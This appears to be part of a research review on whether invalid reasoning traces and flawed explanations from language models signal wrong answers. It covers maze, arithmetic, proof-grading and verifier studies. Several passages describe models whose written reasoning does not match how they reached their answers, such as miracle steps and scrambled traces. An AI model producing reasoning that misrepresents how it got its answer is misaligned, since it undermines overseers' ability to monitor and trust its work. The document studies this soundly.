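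The researchers also tested this model on four other kinds of maze. Across all five kinds, assuming equal numbers of each, about 90% of invalid traces came with a wrong answer before reinforcement learning and 47% did afterwards, compared with overall error rates of 55% and 32%. The validator makes the link between invalid traces and wrong answers somewhat stronger, because it counts a trace as invalid if the plan doesn't match it.

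The fall in trace validity comes from one run, and validity varied between runs. A second model, trained the same way from different random weights, had valid traces for only 58.9% of its correct plans even before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also did not always make traces worse. A model trained on mazes without loops produced valid traces in 42.6% of all its responses before reinforcement learning and 47.8% after.

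The starting point for reinforcement learning seems to matter a good deal. In another experiment, Stechly and colleagues paired some of the training mazes with traces from different mazes, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows results on familiar mazes.

| Share of training traces from another maze | Right plans, before and after | Valid traces among right plans, before and after | Highest possible predictive value afterwards | Base error rate afterwards |
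|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7%, 82.5% | 84.9%, 91.9% | 72% | 17.5% |
| Half | 61.8%, 87.9% | 81.2%, 73.6% | 34% | 12.1% |
| Three quarters | 60.0%, 91.2% | 30.3%, 13.2% | 10% | 8.8% |

The model with the fewest mismatched traces became more accurate and more likely to support its right plans with valid traces. The model with the most mismatched traces became even more accurate, but by the end its invalid traces barely predicted wrong plans. This fits Wen and colleagues' argument that rewarding answers alone favours valid reasoning only when it leads to right answers more often than invalid reasoning does.

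### Training on traces from other problems

Both research teams also trained models on data in which every trace came from a different problem. These "swapped" traces look like real ones but have nothing to do with the maze or question they are paired with. The answers in the training data are still correct, so the model learns to write an irrelevant trace followed by the right answer.

For mazes, this worked surprisingly well. The table gives the share of right plans for models trained on 50,000 mazes of the first kind.

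| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 4.0% | 50.1% | 51.6% |
| Long corridors | 2.8% | 30.8% | 41.7% |
| Open caves | 0.0% | 2.5% | 26.0% |

In arithmetic, swapped traces did slightly worse than no traces at all, and both fell far behind correct ones on long problems.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
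|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The 81.7% in the first column is mostly due to short problems. The swapped model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. Its scores of 16% to 17% on the longest problems are about what it would get by always answering 0.

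A model that writes only irrelevant traces has to find its answers directly, without using the traces. Because all of its traces are invalid, their invalidity can't help predict which answers are wrong.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks need different amounts of step-by-step computation. The unfamiliar mazes have a different structure but still fit on the same grid, whereas longer arithmetic problems require more operations in sequence. The swapped model's scores support this explanation. It was already failing on problems with 11 to 15 operations, and unfamiliarity can't be the reason because those lengths were within its training range.

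Mazes allow the same kind of shortcut as the ball under the cups. A program could work out which cells are one step apart, then which are within two steps, then four, and so on. Ten doublings would cover routes of up to 1,024 steps, more than enough for a grid of 900 cells. A long chain of sums and products is generally harder to shorten.

This explains how a maze model could do without a relevant trace, but not why an irrelevant one helped. The extra tokens may have let the model do more computation before answering. Stechly and colleagues suggest that a trace can work like an addition to the prompt, making a right answer more likely whether or not a person can make sense of it. Or learning to write traces may have taught the small models something general about grids. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

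### Shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces from the right problem, but with the tokens in the opening sentences scrambled and the rest left intact. The models learned to write a jumble followed by normal sentences, so every trace failed the check.

With the first 10% of sentences scrambled, the model was as accurate as one trained on correct traces, scoring 98.5% at 15 operations and 60.1% at 23. This scrambling affected about 21% of the tokens because it always covered whole sentences. With 30% of sentences scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations was 74.9%, far above the 24.7% for a model trained without traces. With three-quarters of the sentences scrambled, the model could not finish most of the longer problems.

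Unlike swapped traces, these jumbles carried useful information. In one example, the model wrote a block of scrambled tokens and then began its normal steps with B = 13 and K = 22, the correct values of two quantities from the scrambled part. In another, it carried over 5 instead of 19, which led to a wrong answer. The answer therefore depended on the trace, but a reader would have had trouble checking the scrambled part.

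This makes scrambled traces a form of leakage, and one that arose without any attempt to deceive a reader.

### Questions about a passage

Unlike arithmetic and mazes, most questions don't have exact rules for every step. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) made question answering checkable by reducing the trace to two steps. The model first names the type of question, then copies the facts it needs from a supplied passage. A program can compare both steps with the correct ones.

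For example, one passage lists Morus Hasratyan's employers, and the question is where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace labels the relation between the two jobs "during" and copies the statement that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. One model labeled the relation "equal" but copied the right statement and answered correctly. Its trace counted as invalid, although the mistake had no obvious bearing on the answer.

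The researchers trained two small models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, on correct traces for three sets of questions. An invalid trace helps predict a wrong answer only if answers with valid traces are wrong less often than answers overall.

| Questions | Model | Wrong after a valid trace | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates (CoTemp QA) | Llama 3.2 1B | 51.8% | 60.5% |
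| | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.8% | 47.1% |
| Web searches (MARCO) | Llama 3.2 1B | 94.8% | 66.3% |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 93.1% | 73.7% |
| Short stories and puzzles (bAbI) | Llama 3.2 1B | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 5.6% |

An invalid trace weakly predicted a wrong answer on the date questions and barely predicted one on bAbI. On bAbI, 71.5% of the Llama model's responses combined a right answer with an invalid trace, and only about 6% of its invalid traces came with wrong answers. Answering these questions didn't require the traces, since training on answers alone gave accuracies of 96.5% and 97.9%, slightly higher than the 94.4% with correct traces.

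On the web searches, answers with invalid traces were wrong less often than answers with valid ones. The scoring may partly explain this. Before training, the two models scored 0% and 1.7%, which suggests that an answer had to match the reference wording closely. If so, a model could find the right passage and give a reasonable answer that still counted as wrong.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained the models on deliberately incorrect traces paired with right answers. On the questions about dates, these traces gave better accuracy than correct ones (63.9% compared with 52.9% for the Qwen model). Incorrect traces weren't better in general, since correct traces gave better accuracy on the web searches for both models and the results on bAbI were mixed. But the experiments show that a model can learn to answer well while writing a justification that doesn't support its answer.

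### What small models can show about large ones

With small models, researchers can change the training data and see which features of a trace result from it. Correct iGSM traces contain only the steps needed for the question, and models trained on them almost never add others. iGSM's creators took this as evidence that the models plan which quantities to calculate. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, and only 40% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they changed only the question at the end of a problem, the original model sometimes calculated quantities that only the old question required. The apparent planning was therefore at least partly a pattern learned from the training examples.

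The arithmetic experiment also shows that invalid reasoning can arise even when no judge scores the traces and training doesn't reward a model for hiding its method. The main model trained only on correct traces, yet as problems went further beyond its training, a growing share of its right answers came with invalid traces. Other causes may add to the problem in large models.

The percentages are unlikely to hold for large reasoning models. The correct traces contained no mistakes followed by corrections, so a model trained on them had no examples of recovering from an error. Large reasoning models often do recover, sometimes without writing the correction down, which would make an invalid step a weaker sign of a wrong answer. But their problems contain fewer of the coincidences that kept iGSM answers correct despite an invalid step, which would make such a step a stronger sign.

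In one test, Stechly and colleagues took a larger model already trained on ordinary text, Qwen3-8B, and fine-tuned it on correct A* traces written as English sentences. On three kinds of maze without loops, it found the right path at least 99.3% of the time. Every right path had a valid trace, so any invalid trace would have meant a wrong path.

On cave-like mazes, which the model hadn't trained on, 53.4% of its plans were correct, and only 33.7% of those correct plans had valid traces. At most 57% of the plans with invalid traces were wrong, compared with 47% of all plans. A version of the model trained to answer without a trace solved 61.5% of the cave mazes, so writing out the search no longer improved its answers.

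## Flawed reasoning in ordinary language as a warning of a wrong answer

A program can check a maze search by replaying it, but most people read justifications in ordinary language, where no program can settle whether each step is valid. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested whether flaws in such explanations are associated with wrong answers. Their result is early and comes from four models that are now obsolete: OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. The models learned to give explanations from a few worked examples in the prompt, which placed the explanation either before or after the answer.

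### Factual and consistent explanations

Ye and Durrett call an explanation factual if the supplied text supports it, and consistent if a reader would judge that the answer follows from it. A valid justification has to be both. When asked how many chapters Yōko Shōji's best-known manga has, InstructGPT wrote that it has 64, a number from a passage about a different manga, and answered 64. That explanation is consistent but not factual. In another case, the model correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then answered that Atzerodt was older, which makes the explanation factual but inconsistent.

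The researchers used 250 questions from each of three datasets. SYNTH consists of short artificial stories about who knows whom, and a program could check the explanations. Adversarial HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs added. For this dataset and the third, e-SNLI, the researchers judged InstructGPT's explanations themselves.

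On adversarial HotpotQA, with the explanation first, factuality matched correctness 80.0% of the time, meaning that the explanation was factual and the answer right, or neither. That sounds impressive, but assuming that every answer was right would have matched 62% of the time. The predictive value of a nonfactual explanation is more informative, and it follows from the published percentages. If m is the share of matches, r the share of right answers and f the share of factual explanations, then the share of cases with both a nonfactual explanation and a wrong answer is

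(m + 1 − r − f) / 2 = (0.800 + 1 − 0.620 − 0.796) / 2 = 0.192.

Of the explanations, 20.4% were nonfactual, and 94% of those came with a wrong answer. The other rows below were calculated the same way, with slight rounding.

| Dataset and model | Order | Nonfactual explanations | Of these, wrong answers | Base error rate | Error rate after a factual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, InstructGPT | Explanation first | 51 | 48 (94%) | 38% | 24% |
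| HotpotQA, InstructGPT | Answer first | 77 | 68 (88%) | 46% | 27% |
| SYNTH, InstructGPT | Explanation first | 68 | 44 (65%) | 42% | 33% |
| SYNTH, InstructGPT | Answer first | 121 | 104 (86%) | 45% | 7% |
| SYNTH, text-davinci-002 | Explanation first | 21 | 17 (81%) | 14% | 8% |
| SYNTH, text-davinci-002 | Answer first | 42 | 39 (93%) | 18% | 3% |

On SYNTH, a false explanation was a better warning of a wrong answer when it came after the answer and so couldn't have influenced it. InstructGPT's explanations supported its answer 95% of the time when written after the answer, compared with 65% when written before. Each SYNTH question has only one right answer, so an explanation that supports a wrong answer has to misstate the story.

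Inconsistency was a much less useful warning because it was rare. On HotpotQA, when the explanation came first, 19 of the 22 inconsistent explanations came with wrong answers, but the model made 95 errors in all. On e-SNLI, 98.8% of explanations were consistent.

The 94% figure calls for some caution because Ye and Durrett chose the HotpotQA questions so that InstructGPT would get about half right. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, and the explanations had failed at the same rates, the predictive value would have been about 74%. Even this estimate depends on just three right answers with nonfactual explanations.

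### From a flaw to a confidence score

Ye and Durrett also used this warning to choose answers. On SYNTH, they went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers and took the first that came with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

No program could check the other explanations exactly, so they approximated factuality by counting shared words. For HotpotQA, the score was

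v = min_i max_P |E_i ∩ P| / |E_i|,

where E_i is the set of words in sentence i of the explanation and P is a paragraph of the source text. Each sentence gets its overlap with the best-matching paragraph, and the worst sentence sets the score. A small calibrator then adjusted the model's probabilities p:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b).

The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The calibrator learned W and b from a few dozen extra questions with known answers.

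The HotpotQA results are average accuracies as the model answered a growing share of the questions, starting with those it was most confident about. The average was 59.6% without explanations, 64.4% with them, and 68.8% with a calibrator trained on 64 examples. On e-SNLI, a calibrator that used only the model's probabilities reached 65.4% accuracy, and adding the explanation score raised this to 68.5%. But that score only measured how many of the explanation's words appeared in the premise, so the gain is weak evidence about validity.

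### The replication on credit decisions

Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, looked for the same link in finance. They had three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, classify 100 loan applicants from a German credit dataset and explain each decision. In 16% to 32% of cases, the explanation had a factuality issue, meaning that at least one sentence was false. In 52% to 82%, it had a causality issue, such as counting a point against the applicant as a reason to approve the loan.

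Yuan and colleagues report that both kinds of issue were significantly related to accuracy for every model, but their statistics don't support this. Each test used 50 cases, so a chi-squared test of whether two yes-or-no properties are related can't give a value above 50. Five of their six values for factuality are above 50, and the highest is 96. The reported values and probabilities match a test of whether the four combinations (right or wrong, with or without an issue) were equally common. That test can give a significant result simply because most explanations had no factual error.

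In one group of 50 decisions, the published figures imply that 3 to 5 of the 8 with a factuality issue were wrong, as were 20 to 22 of the other 42, which is no evidence of a link between factuality issues and wrong decisions. The other groups may show one, but the study doesn't report the predictive value for any of them, so it adds little to Ye and Durrett's result.

### Right answers with faulty steps in mathematics

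More evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can mark the answer and the working separately if the final answer is known. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from four existing tests. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, then had experts find the earliest faulty step in each solution, if there was one. Faults included missing justifications as well as false statements.

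The share of right answers with a faulty step, f, rose steeply with difficulty. Every wrong answer in the collection has a faulty step, because Zheng and colleagues removed the rare exceptions. The predictive value of a faulty step is therefore

b / (b + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base error rate. The last column below assumes that f would stay the same for a more accurate model.

| Problems | Right answers with a faulty step | Predictive value with half the answers wrong | Predictive value with 10% wrong |
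|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.5% | 97% | 76% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 84% | 37% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 76% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH (mostly olympiads) | 51.8% | 66% | 18% |

On school problems, a mistake in the working nearly always led to a wrong answer. On the hardest problems, a faulty step raised the chance of a wrong answer only from 50% to 66%. In practice, models also make more errors on harder problems, which pushes the predictive value of a faulty step back up, as in the machine-checked arithmetic tests.

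A few months later, reasoning models produced a more extreme result. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven evaluators with olympiad medals or research training graded solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek R1 was right 63.2% of the time, but none of those right answers came with a sound solution. All of its solutions were flawed, so the share of flawed solutions with wrong answers was the same as its overall error rate, 36.8%. For o3-mini, 56% of flawed solutions had wrong answers, compared with 52% of all solutions. These percentages probably rest on few problems. The figures for o1, for example, match 8 right answers out of 26, one of them with a sound solution.

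Many olympiad problems have answers that are easy to guess but hard to prove. One asks for every function f such that f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y). A model can find the correct answer, f(x) = kx, by trying it and seeing that it works. Nearly all of the difficulty is in proving that there are no other solutions.

How often a right answer comes with a flawed proof depends on the model as well as the problems. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 expert judges mark about 5,000 proofs by models. On recent competition problems, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got similar numbers of final answers right. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by only 8 percentage points, but o3's fell by almost 30, to 59.5%. If these figures are shares of all answers, both models were wrong about 11% of the time. A flawed proof would then have meant a wrong answer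 roughly 60% of the time for Gemini but under 30% for o3, a difference that their final-answer scores don't show.

Proof-writing has improved quickly since. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and only four scored above 5%. On the 2026 competition, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. The competition requires only proofs, so these scores don't measure how often a flawed proof accompanies a wrong answer. But a model that seldom writes a flawed proof has few right answers with flawed working, so f should fall along with b. The last column of the ProcessBench table is therefore probably too pessimistic for the strongest current models.

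### Who finds the flaw

The figures so far mostly apply to expert readers, and even experts find it hard to judge the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level training, and to as many as two more if the first three disagreed. They dropped about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators could agree. Even on the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed less than half the time. Their results therefore leave out many of the flaws that are hardest to judge.

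Language models have become competent judges of whether a proof is correct. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs, close to the 90.4% agreement between two human judges. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%. However, three of the four models compared were worst at judging their own proofs. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by other models. A model is thus more likely to miss flaws in its own reasoning than in another model's.

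Models do worse when they have to assess how serious a flaw is. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), models sorted olympiad proofs into four grades without a reference solution, and the best, o3, matched the human grade 54.0% of the time. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs so that each proof would lose a chosen number of points out of seven. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two human graders scored 0.76 on the 48 proofs, higher than any of the 20 models tested. The humans gave the same grade only 58% of the time, but were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

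Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading without retraining the models. Their method has a model write a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair the defences are, focusing mostly on the grades that look most promising. Its kappa score was 26.4% higher than that of an earlier grader, ProofGrader.

A checker can correctly reject an argument without finding its flaw. Models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) were very good at guessing whether a proof was correct, but did much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. A good guess may be enough to decide whether to trust an answer, but not to repair the argument.

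### Withholding an answer when its justification fails

A system can check the reasoning behind its answer to decide when not to answer. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested this with pairs of language models and no extra training. One model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims. The other, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim in each of up to 12 rounds. The system reports the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

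The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge in many fields. In the table, coverage is the share of questions for which the system reports an answer. The last two columns give the predictive value of a failed check and the base error rate.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Coverage | Accuracy of reported answers | Wrong among withheld answers | Wrong overall |
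|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 48% | 23% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 37% | 22% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 9% | 6% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5-pro (up to six attempts) | 75% | 97.3% | 20% | 7% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 69% | 54% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 78% | 80% |

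On GPQA, answers that failed the check were more likely to be wrong for every pair of model and verifier, usually with an error rate about twice the base rate or more. Most of the withheld answers were still right. With Flash-Lite as the verifier, for example, the system withheld 43% of Gemini's answers, and only 9% of those were wrong. It therefore makes more sense to send withheld answers to a stronger model or a person than to discard them.

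In the last row, the check was slightly worse than useless. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku lacked the knowledge to evaluate the hardest answers, so it accepted them and challenged the ones it partly understood. They suggest that users can treat such a collapse as a sign not to trust the method, but users would need the correct answers to notice it.

Asking the same model several times is a simpler way to decide when to answer. When Sonnet answered each GPQA question eight times and reported only unanimous answers, it covered 72% of the questions with 91.5% accuracy. A stricter version of the deliberation did slightly worse on both measures, covering 65% with 89.9% accuracy, but needed fewer model calls.

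The two methods catch different errors, which is some of the best evidence that a failed justification is itself a warning of a wrong answer. Among the 142 questions on which all eight answers agreed, the error rate was 4% (4 of 107) when the argument also survived the verifier's challenges and 23% (8 of 35) when it didn't. Questions with unanimous answers are presumably easy for the model, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

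### What readers do with explanations

People who read a model's explanation are also checkers, though usually less careful ones. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether difficult claims were true. Some had no help, some read passages from Wikipedia, and some read an explanation by ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right 78% of the time.

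| | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Explanations were as helpful as passages overall and took less than half the time to read, but they misled people when ChatGPT was wrong. Readers rejected 35% of its wrong verdicts and 13% of its right ones. A rejected verdict was therefore wrong about 43% of the time, roughly double the base error rate of 22%. Rejection was a useful warning, but readers did not reject most of the wrong verdicts. Showing readers arguments for both sides reduced their reliance on wrong explanations, though they did no better overall than people who read the passages.

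Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether visible flaws make people more careful. They gave 308 people questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional model. When the responses included no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because most people get these questions wrong.

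Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One response included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with about 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 83.3% when the explanation was consistent, and 69.7% when it was inconsistent. A consistent explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, and a contradiction roughly cancelled this effect.

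Even so, about seven in ten readers accepted an answer whose own explanation contradicted it. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction. To catch those errors, readers had to know the facts or look them up, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

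### Why the warning fails

An answer can be right after someone reports a flaw in its justification because the flaw was harmless, because the answer came by the direct path, or because the checker was mistaken. The earlier formula for s, the chance that an answer is right when its justification is invalid, covers harmless flaws and the direct path. Mistaken checkers need another term. Let q be the share of reported flaws that aren't real, and w the error rate among answers with valid justifications. The predictive value of a reported flaw is then

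(1 − q)(1 − s) + q·w.

If 20% of answers with flawed reasoning are still right, and 5% of answers with sound reasoning are wrong, then 80% of the answers flagged by a perfect checker will be wrong. If 30% of the checker's reports of flawed reasoning are mistaken, that figure drops to 57.5%.

The clearest evidence of harmless flaws comes from the machine-checked arithmetic problems, where coincidences often kept the final number right. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes similar cases in ordinary mathematical writing. A solution may round too early when the question asks for only one decimal place, or find 9 and 20 instead of 7 and 22 when the question asks only for their sum. A checker can ignore some harmless flaws if its instructions allow for them. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells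 the model to accept small gaps that are easy to fill and to reject a proof only for a specific flaw that can't be fixed. That should raise the predictive value, but it wouldn't help with the wrong pair of numbers, because that mistake is serious even though the sum is right.

The text sometimes shows that a model took the direct path to its answer. In a "miracle step", the written work leads to one answer and the model gives another. In one example, a model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line wrote x = 73, which was correct. The model must have got 73 some other way than by solving the equation. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute many of the right answers in their study to guesses and shortcuts, but they inferred this from the solutions and didn't test it by changing the reasoning.

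Flawed reasoning can still warn of a wrong answer when the model didn't use that reasoning to reach the answer. When Ye and Durrett's models answered before explaining, the explanations couldn't have affected the answers, yet most answers with nonfactual explanations were wrong.

Most evidence about checkers concerns flaws they miss. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined 50 solutions on which ProofGrader's scores differed clearly from the experts'. The grader tended to reward sophisticated language and a structure that matched the marking scheme. For example, it gave too much credit to an elaborate argument about paths that never proved that the paths don't cross. Such mistakes make a checker accept more wrong answers, but they don't make a flaw it reports a less reliable sign of a wrong answer.

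There is much less evidence about false alarms. Flash-Lite's rejections may have been false alarms, since about nine in ten of the withheld answers were right. But Sedoc and colleagues didn't have experts read the rejected arguments, so Flash-Lite may have rejected good arguments, or correctly rejected bad arguments for right answers that Gemini could give without them.
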